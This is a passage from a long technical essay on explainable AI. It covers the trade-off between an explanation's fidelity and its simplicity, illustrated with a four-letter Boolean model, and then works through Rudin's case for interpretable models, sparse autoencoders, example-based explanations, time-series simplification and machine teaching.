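| 4 | (A and B) or (C and D) | 16/16 (100%) |

Allowing a third letter does not make the best formula more accurate. A formula without D must give the same answer on C as on CD, on AC as on ACD, and on BC as on BCD, because the inputs in each pair differ only in D. But the model outputs no on C, AC and BC and yes on CD, ACD and BCD. The formula therefore makes exactly one mistake in each pair, so it makes at least three in total, and "A and B" makes only three. By symmetry, the same holds for formulas that leave out A, B or C.

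Adding a third letter can still change which mistakes occur. "A and B" wrongly gives no on CD, ACD and BCD, while "(A and B) or C" wrongly gives yes on C, AC and BC. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a wrong yes would prefer the shorter formula, and someone who mainly wants to avoid a wrong no might accept the longer one.

Suppose each formula receives a penalty of λ per letter and a penalty of 1 for each input on which it disagrees with the model. The total is 4λ for the full formula, 3 + 2λ for "A and B", 5 + λ for "A", and 7 for "always no". The full formula has the lowest total when λ is below 1.5, "A and B" when λ is between 1.5 and 2, and "always no" when λ is above 2. "A" never has the lowest total on its own, though it ties with "A and B" and "always no" at λ = 2. A gradual change in λ can therefore change the explanation abruptly, from four letters to two and then to none. A hard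 limit on size could also select "A", if the limit were one letter.

The right value of λ or K depends on the person and the task, so neither version of the objective can determine it. Weld proposes letting the user make part of the choice by starting with a simple explanation and asking for more detail where they want it, for example only for women over 50.

### When the conflict disappears

Whether fidelity and comprehensibility conflict depends on the model. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two extremes, both with 100 inputs. In one, the output depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold. A single sentence explains this model completely, so the shortest useful explanation is also the most faithful. In the other, the model is a table with a different output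 for every combination of inputs. A faithful explanation of this model has to mention all 100 inputs, and any shorter explanation loses information.

The letter model lies between these extremes, since explaining it perfectly takes four letters. For some models, local explanations avoid the conflict while a global one does not. Nofshin and colleagues imagine a loan system that uses either the credit score or the savings account, depending on the applicant. One feature is enough for a faithful explanation of each decision, but the feature varies between applicants. The letter model behaves similarly. "A and B" explains the yes on ABC, and "C and D" explains the yes on ACD. Each explanation is short, but someone who applies the first to ACD will get it wrong.

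Nofshin and colleagues chose models with trade-offs for their experiments because otherwise different explanations would not have led to different performance. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how common such trade-offs are in practice, but they do show that the best compromise varies. Faithfulness mattered for predicting the model's output and for checking whether it used a forbidden feature, while the value of brevity depended on how much information users could process.

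A general theorem supports a weaker version of Weld's claim. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model's outputs, and proves that any explanation shorter than this program must have some error. The shortest program may be much shorter than the model as written, so a model can sometimes be simplified without losing fidelity. For example, the eight-letter version of the letter model's formula shrinks to four letters with no loss. Once all the redundancy is gone, any further simplification introduces some error, but the error may be very small, as it is for "A and B" when each letter is rarely present.

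The size of the shortest faithful explanation also depends on its vocabulary. If the reader already knows P as "A and B" and Q as "C and D", the formula "P or Q" explains the model perfectly with two symbols, and "P" alone matches it on 13 of 16 inputs. This vocabulary gives the same model a much steeper frontier, but someone has to teach the reader what P and Q mean.

A vocabulary can also make perfect fidelity impossible, however long the explanation. Suppose the surrogate gives each letter a number of points and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. With 2 points each for A and B, 3 each for C and D, and a threshold of 6, it agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 inputs and fails only on AB. No choice of points can match the model on all 16, because AB and CD together contain the same letters as AC and BD together, so the two pairs have the same total points. The model outputs yes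 on AB and CD and no on AC and BD, but if AB and CD both reach the threshold, at least one of AC and BD must reach it too.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of this limit from image recognition. A model might classify any sepia-toned photograph as "retro". LIME explains image classifications by the presence or absence of patches, and no list of patches, however long, can express that the model relied on the colour of the whole picture. The explainer would need a different kind of feature, such as overall colour tone.

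### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that for decisions about parole or medical treatment, developers should avoid this trade-off by building a model that people can read. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the black box either.

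If a neural network with thousands of weights matched the letter model's four-letter formula on all 16 inputs, the formula would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the network's outputs. Rudin would answer that the network is then unnecessary, and this seems right. But her argument that explanations must be wrong holds only if the model has no equivalent short enough to read. Any readable replacement for such a model would give different outputs on some inputs, so the disagreement between Rudin and her critics is largely about whether the replacement would predict real outcomes less accurately.

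Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. When the data consist of meaningful features, she finds little difference between neural networks and much simpler classifiers. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Being able to understand the results led to larger gains because it exposed errors in the data.

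*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this possibility. It constructs a case in which the true pattern in the world is arbitrarily complicated, but a nearly optimal model has a completely faithful and much shorter explanation. The pattern's complexity lies in tiny differences in probability that hardly affect prediction quality. This proves that accuracy does not always require complexity, but not that it rarely does. Weld agrees with Rudin for problems with a moderate number of meaningful features, but reported in 2018 that readable models did not perform nearly as well on text, sound, images and video, which can have millions of features.

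One reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are simplifications too. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates to scientific models, which idealise their subject but still help people understand it. An interpretable model approximates the world and a surrogate approximates a black box, so on this view neither should have to be perfect, as long as people know its limits and test it. The comparison is fair for understanding in general, but it omits a difference that matters to someone facing a decision. An interpretable model may be wrong about the defendant, but it still shows the rule the court applied, whereas a surrogate may misstate that rule.

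Rudin gives an example of how this can happen. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could closely match COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations. The surrogate "B and E" matches the outputs of the letter model in the same way. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates summaries of predictions.

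An imperfect explanation can still expose a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words that had mattered, though none of them relates to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of these were in the atheism class. This was enough to see that the classifier would fail elsewhere, even without a complete account of how it worked. LIME can also estimate how well each explanation fits the model near the input and show the user that estimate, so the user knows more than just that 10% of all explanations are wrong. It is harder to rule out the mistake of trusting a bad model because its explanation looks sensible. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges a study, cited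 by critics, in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations even for completely untrained models.

A black box can't always be replaced. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that older systems, and those owned by someone else, can only be explained afterwards. It also cites work by Bell and colleagues, who found that in two areas of public policy, interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

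*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a more recent reply, tries to measure what is at stake by turning each explanation into a model that makes its own predictions and comparing its performance with the black box's. The gap was small on the datasets tested, so a user could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. The paper adds that this does not settle the debate, which also concerns people's ability to audit and contest decisions. Its surrogates all add up separate contributions, so they cannot get credit for conveying how features interact. Their predictions could be close to the letter model's without conveying that A works with B, and C with D.

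### Sparse autoencoders

Current research on language models uses the same kind of objective inside the model. A language model represents each piece of text at each layer as a long list of numbers, its activations. The single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, and one hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and then reconstructs the original list from them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, train theirs on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, by minimising

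‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is a squared error and the second a price for complexity, as in the objective for global surrogates. The autoencoder does not replace the language model, but it gives researchers a shorter description of the model's internal activity, which they can test by intervening. He and colleagues used selected features to steer the model towards refusing requests.

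To measure fidelity, researchers can replace a language model's original activations with the reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts text. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports these results for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. One measure, called loss recovered, is 100% if the reconstruction works as well as the original activations and 0% if it works no better than removing them.

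| Active features | Increase in prediction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.521 | 93.0% |
| 40 | 0.339 | 95.4% |
| 80 | 0.222 | 97.0% |
| 320 | 0.038 | 99.5% |

Each feature added between 80 and 320 reduces the prediction error by only about a twelfth as much as each feature added between 20 and 40. Unlike the letter model's frontier, this frontier has no early point where the description becomes perfect.

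The number of active features is only a proxy for comprehensibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict where the feature is active. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, autoencoders with about 80 active features recovered 98.5 to 98.7% of the loss and scored 0.82 to 0.83 for interpretability. With about 160 active features, recovery rose to 99.0%, but the score fell to 0.78. The larger explanation was slightly more faithful, but its individual features were harder to describe. Because a language model wrote the descriptions, the score is only indirect evidence of how well people would understand the features.

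How much fidelity the extra features add also depends on how it is measured. When He and colleagues went from 80 to 160 active features, the language model generally worked better with the reconstructed activations, but the share of variance explained barely changed. Explained variance can also overstate fidelity if a few huge values dominate the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one autoencoder for Gemma-3-1B left only 8% of the total variance unexplained, but 17% of the variance in what the paper classes as content.

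Two descriptions at the same point on the frontier can preserve different things. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal error and equal sparsity even though each is better for a different purpose. In the letter model, "A and B" and "C and D" each have two letters and agree with the model on 13 inputs, but only the first is right about AB and only the second is right about CD.

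Choosing a description by its position on the frontier alone can favour the wrong one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on an artificial model whose true features were known. When allowed fewer active features than the model used, the trained autoencoder mixed features together and had a smaller error than an autoencoder with the correct ones. In the letter model, the surrogate "at least three letters are present" likewise has higher fidelity than "A and B", although it hides the pairs.

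For autoencoders, the frontier shows only what the available methods can achieve, whereas in the letter model one can check every formula. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lets the number of active features vary with the complexity of the input, and reports smaller errors at the same average sparsity. The choice among autoencoders also depends on their use. *SAEBench* (2025) found that the best sparsity varied considerably between tasks, and that 50 to 150 active features was a reasonable compromise. One design was far better at separating features from each other, although its reconstruction was slightly less faithful.

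### Leaving things out without saying anything false

Missing detail counts as error in all these frontiers, but Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that it need not. They propose "Explanatory AI", meaning systems that explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's professional context, typically with the help of a language model. In their view, omitting computational steps or secondary factors makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, provided that what remains is true of the model. They also accept a coarser account if it keeps the structure that matters for the decision and the user is told that it is approximate, but they never accept naming a reason that the model did not use, however plausible.

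This is close to the distinction between soundness and completeness, and it changes the frontier for the letter model. Suppose an explanation may leave some inputs open, but every answer it does give must be correct. The most it can then settle is:

| Letters | A best explanation | Inputs settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | "A and B gives yes." | 4 of 16 |
| 3 | "A and B gives yes. Otherwise, if C is missing, the answer is no." | 10 of 16 |
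| 4 | the full formula | 16 of 16 |

Adding the third letter now helps a great deal. The formula "(A and B) or C" answers all 16 inputs but gets three wrong, whereas the three-letter explanation in this table leaves six inputs unanswered and gets the rest right. So Meske and colleagues are right that a less detailed explanation need not be less true. The trade-off is now between length and completeness, and the user can see which inputs the explanation doesn't cover.

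That advantage depends on users noticing the gaps. Xuan and colleagues found that most people did not recognise when an explanation left a question open. Meske and colleagues cite this work as a warning that easily understood formats can encourage unsupported conclusions. As the stakes rise, Meske and colleagues want stricter checks and fewer omissions, with experts in the field deciding which factors an explanation must always include. Their own evidence comes from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. The nurses wanted explanations tied to the care of a particular patient and showed no interest in how an algorithm works, but the study did not test whether such explanations would help them understand a model better. In the letter model, a reader who assumes the answer is no wherever the three-letter explanation gives no answer ends up with the surrogate "A and B" again, including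 its three errors.

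## Examples as explanations, and what makes an example complex

An explainer can also show examples instead of stating the rule. For the letter model, these might be "AB gives yes", "CD gives yes" and "AC gives no". Several kinds of explanation consist of examples, but most do not aim to convey the model's rule.

### Kinds of example

A prototype is a typical case, and a criticism is a case that the prototypes represent poorly. MMD-critic, a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016, selects both. It starts from a similarity score k for every pair of inputs, and measures how far the prototypes are from the data as a whole by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

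MMD² = (average k among the data) − 2 × (average k between data and prototypes) + (average k among the prototypes)

MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, always taking the one that lowers this value the most. The middle term favours inputs that resemble much of the data, and the last term counts against prototypes that resemble each other. To find criticisms, the method then calculates for every remaining input x

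w(x) = (average k between x and the data) − (average k between x and the prototypes)

and selects inputs for which w(x) is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

The letter model outputs yes on seven inputs. The similarity of two inputs starts at 1 and halves for each letter that only one of them contains, so AB and ABC score 1/2, and AB and CD score 1/16.

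| Input | Average similarity to all seven | Similarity to ABCD | w, with ABCD as the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 0.50 | 1 | (prototype) |
| ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| AB, CD | 0.37 | 0.25 | +0.12 |

ABCD has the highest average similarity, so it becomes the first prototype. If the method stops there, AB and CD become the criticisms. ABCD faithfully shows what a typical yes looks like, but it is nearly useless for finding the rule because it contains every letter. The criticisms show the two pairs only by chance, since MMD-critic used the model's outputs only to select the seven inputs and relied on the similarity score for everything after that.

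Other explanations show the training cases behind a prediction. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if a given training case had counted for less. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, class this as an estimate made after the fact rather than a faithful account, and note that it takes a lot of computing time. Training cases can faithfully show how the model came to behave as it does, which an auditor cannot learn from its outputs alone. If the letter model had learned the part about C and D from mislabelled records, a good list of influential cases would lead the auditor to those records.

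A counterfactual is the nearest case with a different output. For ABC, one counterfactual is BC, because removing A changes the output from yes to no. A counterfactual is faithful if the model does give it a different output and no closer input gets one. One query is enough to check the output, but checking that no closer input exists takes a search. Even a correct counterfactual reveals little about the rest of the model. AC is just as close to ABC as BC is, so a person who sees only BC learns that A mattered but may not realise that B did too. For ABCD, the four nearest inputs that get a no (AC, AD, BC and BD) are each two letters away. Lists of the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly also consist of examples, but they describe one part of a network rather than its output.

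Finally, an explainer can choose a set of labelled cases meant to convey the whole rule. This is the only kind of example explanation in which the person has to reconstruct the model, and choosing such cases for a particular learner is the subject of machine teaching. The person can infer the wrong rule even though every case shows the model's output correctly, so the relevant measure is achieved fidelity, the agreement between the model and the rule the person infers. Someone who sees that AB and CD give yes might infer, like the reader of the bar chart, that any two letters are enough, in which case the achieved fidelity is 12/16.

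### How many cases to show

Su and colleagues describe a trade-off for explanations that show the training cases behind a prediction. An explanation is complete if it shows every case the model used, but a person may not be able to take in hundreds of cases. Showing fewer makes the explanation simpler but less complete. The developer can also make the model use fewer cases, which keeps the explanation complete and short but may make the predictions worse.

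An incomplete selection can also mislead. Suppose a model classifies ABC by a majority vote of five training cases: ABC, AB and ABCD, labelled yes, and AC and BC, labelled no. It predicts yes by three votes to two. If the explanation shows only ABC, AC and BC, two of the three cases shown contradict the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest cases whose majority agrees with the prediction. That removes the contradiction, but a selection such as ABC, AB and ABCD makes a close vote look unanimous.

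To build models of this kind, Su and colleagues take a trained language model and use the list of numbers it computes for a text just before its final decision. They then replace the final decision step with a simple classifier, the "wrapper box". They tried three:

- nearest neighbours, in which the most similar training texts vote
- a decision tree, in which the training texts that ended up at the same leaf vote
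- clusters, in which the text takes the majority label of the closest group of training texts

They tested the wrappers on detecting toxic statements and on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three original language models were 81 to 83% accurate on the first task and 90 to 92% on the second. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across these models. For the most accurate model, it also gives the median number of training examples they had to remove to change a prediction.

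| Wrapper | Accuracy change, toxic statements | Accuracy change, inference | Examples to remove, toxic statements | Examples to remove, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0 to +1.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 | 211 | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | −0.2 to +0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 | 24 (found for 12% of inputs) | 89 (found for 3% of inputs) |
| Clusters | −1.0 to −0.2 | −2.8 to −0.1 | 6,377 | 140,523 |

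Most of the accuracy losses are small, but accuracy doesn't reflect some of the decline in performance. When detecting toxic statements, one decision tree lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, but the share of toxic statements it caught fell by 12 points.

A complete explanation using clusters would have to show thousands of training texts, judging by the last two columns. Clusters look simplest because only two or three of them support each prediction, but the centre of a cluster is an average of internal numbers, which nobody can read as a text, so the explanation would have to include all the training texts in the cluster.

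The nearest-neighbour results show a limit of complete explanations. The neighbours that voted are a complete record of the vote, but removing them often does not change the prediction, because the next-nearest texts replace them and usually have the same label. Someone who contests a decision by disputing the texts shown may find that hundreds more support it.

A wrapper's examples are faithful only to the wrapper, whose predictions can differ from those of the original language model. Su and colleagues do not claim to explain the original model, and they have not yet tested with users how many examples are too many.

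### The size of an example

The number m counts a one-line message and a ten-page contract as one example each. A better measure of what the learner has to take in also considers the size of each example. Example complexity can combine the two by adding up the sizes:

example complexity of a set S = sum of size(x) over all examples x in S

If the size of an input in the letter model is its number of letters, the example ABCD has a complexity of 4, and so do AB and CD together. If we counted only the number of examples, ABCD would be half as complex as the pair. Adding AC, AD, BC and BD, for all of which the model outputs "no", raises the complexity to 12.

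Like the size of a surrogate, this measure is only a proxy for effort. The empty input has size 0, but a person still has to read it and its label, so one might add a fixed amount for each example. AB also implies that C and D are absent, and a reader who checks for that must take in four facts rather than two.

Smaller examples take less time to read, and they can also be easier to interpret because they leave fewer possible rules to consider. Suppose a learner expects the model to output yes only when an example contains one particular combination of letters. If the output for ABCD is yes, there are 15 possible combinations, from A alone to all four letters together. If the output for AB is yes, there are only three: A alone, B alone, and both together.

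The University of Bergen and the Valencian Research Institute for AI run a joint project on example-based explanation. The project aims to find mathematical measures of simplicity that correlate well with what human learners find simple, according to the University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* page.

Removing details from an example makes it simpler but can make its label false. For instance, if the model outputs yes for ABC and AB but no for BC, the explainer can remove C from ABC and keep the label yes, but removing A would make that label false. The explainer can avoid this by running the model on every simplified example and keeping only those with the original output.

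Even then, the simplified example may be incomplete. ABCD can shrink to AB or to CD without changing the output, because either pair is enough by itself. Each version therefore leaves out the other pair.

### Straightening a curve

The Bergen and Valencia researchers have worked on this mainly for time series, sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use or a heartbeat trace. A time series is hard to use as an example because people rarely know which of its many small rises and falls matter. The researchers therefore replace the curve with a few straight lines.

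Telle, Ferri and Håvardstun (2024), in *Optimal Robust Simplifications for Explaining Time Series Classifications*, choose the lines by minimising

α × error + β × number of segments + γ × fragility

The error is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the original curve and the simplified one. Fragility is the share of 10,000 random variations of the simplified curve that the classifier puts in the other class. Each variation moves every corner of the curve up or down by at most 10% of the range of the data. The three Greek letters are weights that the user sets. The classifier must also give every candidate the same output as the original.

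Checking every possible simplification would take too long, so the algorithm first lists those that score best on error and number of segments, then tests only those on the classifier. This sometimes limits what it can find. For one heartbeat, Telle and colleagues listed the million best-scoring candidates and got practically the same five segments however much weight they gave to fragility. They think almost all of the million were near-copies of one another.

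In their main demonstration, a neural network classified days as weekends or weekdays from the number of pedestrians per hour on a street in Melbourne's Chinatown. The researchers took three prototypes of each of the two classes, which were labelled Red and Blue. They could not see a rule in the original curves, but in the simplified ones only the Blue curves began with a steep fall. So they guessed that the network outputs Blue if the count at hour 0 exceeds the count at hour 5 by more than 250. This rule agreed with the network on 94.5% of the 363 days. For a network that separates winter from summer by household electricity use in Italy, a rule based on two daily peaks agreed on 91% of 1,096 days.

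These percentages are an early form of achieved fidelity, with the researchers as the learners. They knew the method and the data, and nobody else tried to guess the rules. After the check, they found that a threshold of 325 instead of 250 would have raised agreement on the Chinatown data to 99.7%. They noticed only in retrospect that the classifier's outputs on the varied curves suggested a higher threshold. The change would also have lowered the rule's accuracy at telling weekends from weekdays from 97% to 96.7%. The less faithful rule was therefore more accurate than both the revised rule and the network, whose accuracy was 96.4%.

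Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, dropped the strict condition and measured how often simplification preserves the output. They define

complexity = average share of the original points that the simplified curves keep

loyalty = share of curves whose simplified version gets the same output as the original

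Loyalty, like fidelity, may be high only because one class is much more common than the other. The researchers therefore also report kappa loyalty, (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a classifier puts 90% of the original curves and all the simplified ones in the same class, p₀ and pₑ are both 0.9, so kappa loyalty is 0.

The study compared four simplification algorithms on 28 public datasets, training a neural network on each and simplifying 100 curves at many levels. The table shows the average share of points each algorithm had to keep to reach a given loyalty.

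| Loyalty | Optimal Simplification | Ramer–Douglas–Peucker | Visvalingam–Whyatt | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| 85% | 14% | 15% | 15% | 24% |
| 90% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 30% |
| 95% | 22% | 26% | 25% | 39% |

Optimal Simplification minimises a weighted sum of the error and the number of segments, but is slow on long series. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker is much faster. It draws a line between the endpoints, finds the point farthest from that line, splits the curve there if the distance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on each part. Bottom-Up's figures are partly an artefact, because Marti-Perez and colleagues had to count the short connecting segments and its designers did not.

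On average, the researchers could discard about three quarters of the points and still preserve 95% of the outputs, but results varied widely between datasets. On one dataset of curves with 150 points, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker needed only two segments for 95% loyalty. On another, with 176 points and 37 classes, it needed 138 segments. Simplification worked best on curves with a regular pattern.

Loyalty measures whether the classifier still gives the same output, but a learner may need other information from the curve. To investigate this, Marti-Perez and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, four simplified prototypes of each class and asked it to classify 50 simplified test curves. They scored its answers against the network's outputs on the original curves. Across eight two-class datasets, the best agreement averaged 82%, when the simplified curves kept 39% of the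 points. Agreement was usually lower with the full curves and with very simple ones.

On a dataset of heartbeats, twelve segments were enough for 95% loyalty, but GPT-4.1 did best with 53 segments, out of a possible 95. An example with enough detail for the classifier can evidently still be too sparse for the learner. The exact optimum is uncertain, because the best agreement on this dataset, 86%, was measured on 50 test curves and has a standard error of about five percentage points. The learner was also a language model, and a person may find different curves easy.

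### How simple a drawing can be

The same group looked for the smallest drawing that still works as an example in *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models* (Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025). They used about 50 drawings of each of 20 objects, including a house, a cat and a sword, from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a given object. They then simplified every drawing step by step with the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm. One car, for example, went from 48 line segments to 17, then 12, then 7.

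The learners were six models that process both images and text, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received the drawings either as pictures or as text listing the coordinates of the lines, and had to name the object without a list of options. The measure for an object c is

teaching size of c = smallest number of segments in any drawing of c that the model identifies in at least a share ρ of N attempts

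Repeating the attempts matters because the models' answers vary, and a single correct answer could be luck.

The models generally needed fewer segments and made fewer mistakes with pictures than with coordinates. But objects that were simple as pictures tended to be simple as coordinates too. A model that is unsure will more readily guess "house" than "envelope", which gives common objects an advantage. Freitas and colleagues allowed for this by using the frequency of each word in books to estimate the learner's prior, meaning how strongly it favours an answer before seeing the drawing. With this adjustment, the ranking of objects by simplicity was still similar for pictures and coordinates.

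They suggest that either the models represent pictures and coordinates in closely connected ways, or some concepts are simpler than others in any format. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, because both formats came from the same drawings and the same simplification algorithm. An object that people draw with many lines would therefore tend to need many segments in either format.

The useful part for explanations is the method, which measures an example's size by what a learner can still recognise. The number of segments needed depends on how much the learner can fill in, and newer models may need fewer. These models could also already recognise houses before they were given the drawing. A person learning the letter model from examples doesn't already have a name for its rule, so they may need more than the minimum that would be enough for recognition.

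### Human teachers prefer simple examples

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple examples help people infer something new. In their first experiment, 151 participants acted as teachers by making necklaces of ten beads in two colours, which can be written as strings of 0s and 1s. Each of 18 imaginary villages liked three motifs (patterns of two or three beads), and the teacher had to show all three in a single necklace. Teachers could earn a bonus if later participants learned well from their necklaces.

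Any necklace of this kind fits several sets of motifs. For the motifs 000, 11 and 001, a teacher could make 0000000111 or 0001100011. The first also fits 13 wrong sets of three motifs, and the second fits 46. Ham and colleagues compared the teachers with two programs. One picked at random among all valid necklaces, and the other favoured necklaces from which an ideal learner would be more likely to recover the right motifs.

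All the necklaces had ten beads, so the number of beads couldn't measure their complexity. The researchers estimated each sequence's algorithmic complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity). A regular alternation of colours scores about 24 and an irregular sequence about 29. People's necklaces scored on average 0.57 lower than the random ones. The program that considered the learner also chose simpler necklaces than chance, by 0.24, although nobody had told it to prefer simplicity. Simple necklaces contain fewer different patterns, so there are fewer ways to misinterpret them, much as AB leaves fewer possible reasons for a yes than ABCD.

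In the second experiment, 295 new participants each saw one necklace per village, named the three motifs and made two new necklaces with them. They did not know whether a person or a program had made each necklace. Participants identified the most motifs from necklaces made by human teachers, followed by those from the program that considered the learner, and then those from the random program. Participants also did better on both tasks with simpler necklaces.

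The benefit was limited. Participants identified about one of the three motifs on average, slightly fewer than a simulated learner that assumed the necklaces were random. In 30% of trials they named motifs that the necklace did not contain, which may mean that some were not paying attention. The experiment also did not vary complexity independently of a necklace's other features, so those features could account for some of the apparent benefit of simplicity.

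Ham and colleagues identified one such feature. To teach the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make the necklace 0010010100, where the motifs follow one another from the left with no beads between them. The program that modelled the learner selected 1000000101, where a reader has to find the motifs among repeated beads. The human necklace is also slightly simpler (27.0 against 27.7), but a preference for simplicity alone did not predict the teachers' choices well. Combining the program's model of the learner with the assumption that learners read from left to right predicted those choices best.

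## Machine teaching: choosing examples for a particular learner

In the necklace experiment, participants learned more from the program that modelled the learner than from the program that picked examples at random. Machine teaching is the general study of how to choose examples for a learner. Whereas a learning algorithm looks for a model that fits its data, a machine teacher starts with a target model and looks for data that will lead a particular learner to it.

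A teacher who already knows a concept may still need examples to convey it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but cannot put that ability directly into her students' minds, so she picks rocks to show them. It also mentions teachers who know how the target behaves on every input but have no short description of it. Someone explaining a black box is in much the same position, since they can query the model for its outputs but have no formula to give. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists explainable AI among the field's recent applications, along with pedagogy and reinforcement learning.

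### The teacher's problem

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η × TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the teaching set. MachineLearning is the learner, a procedure that turns data into a model, and θ̂ is the model it produces from D. TeachingRisk measures how far θ̂ is from what the teacher wants. TeachingCost measures the burden of D, such as the number of examples or, for a human student, the effort of absorbing them. η (eta) is how much additional TeachingRisk the teacher will accept to reduce TeachingCost by one unit. Someone explaining a model could use 1 − achieved fidelity as TeachingRisk and example complexity as TeachingCost.

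The teacher can also limit one of the two quantities and minimize the other. One version looks for the teaching set that takes the least effort while keeping the risk within a limit ε. If ε = 0, the learner has to reach the target exactly. The other version looks for the teaching set with the lowest risk whose effort stays within a limit B.

A good teaching set for one learner may mislead another, because the learner is part of the formula. Zhu and colleagues show this with a line through the origin, y = θx, whose target slope is 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares infers this slope from the single point (1, 1). A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, minimises (θx − y)² + λθ² and so infers the slope xy/(x² + λ). With λ = 1, it infers a slope of 1/2 from the same point. The teacher can get it to infer a slope of 1 by showing it (1, 2), which is not on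 the target line.

Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may attach any label to an input a "lying teacher". An explanation needs an honest teacher, because a false label would misrepresent the model's output. The honest teacher can still get close to the target of 1 by choosing a point farther out. From (10, 10), the ridge learner infers 100/101, or about 0.99, but no single point on the line will give it exactly 1.

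### Two examples for a threshold

Suppose a model takes whole numbers from 1 to 100 and outputs yes if the number is at least 37. The learner knows the rule is a threshold but not where it lies, which leaves 101 possibilities, including "always yes" and "always no". The examples "36 gives no" and "37 gives yes" eliminate all but one. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, in *Teaching a black-box learner*, point out that the two points nearest the threshold, one on either side, are enough no matter how many points there are.

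A learner who asks for labels without a teacher's help can halve the remaining range with each question. This takes up to 7 questions for 100 numbers and 20 for a million, while a teacher needs only two examples in either case. Zhu and colleagues estimate that locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 random examples or about 10 well-chosen questions.

On a continuous scale, no point is nearest to the threshold, so two examples always leave a gap. The teacher can make the gap as small as they like, but only by using numbers with more digits. The examples 0.29 and 0.31 locate a threshold of 0.3 to within 0.01, while 0.2999 and 0.3001 locate it a hundred times more precisely. But a learner that always places the threshold halfway between the nearest no and the nearest yes learns 0.3 exactly from 0.2 and 0.4. The strictest form of the support vector machine, a standard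 type of classifier, follows this rule, and two points are enough to teach it a flat boundary in any number of dimensions.

This depends on the learner expecting a threshold. The examples "36 gives no" and "37 gives yes" also fit the rule "odd numbers give yes", which agrees with the model on exactly half of the numbers from 1 to 100.

### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned the number of examples into a general measure. Let C be the set of rules the learner considers possible. A set of labelled examples teaches a rule c if c is the only rule in C that fits all of them. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples needed for its hardest rule:

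TD(C) = max over c in C of (number of examples in the smallest set that teaches c)

The teaching dimension of the thresholds is 2. The definition includes no assumption about how the learner chooses between rules that fit the examples, so the teacher has to eliminate every alternative.

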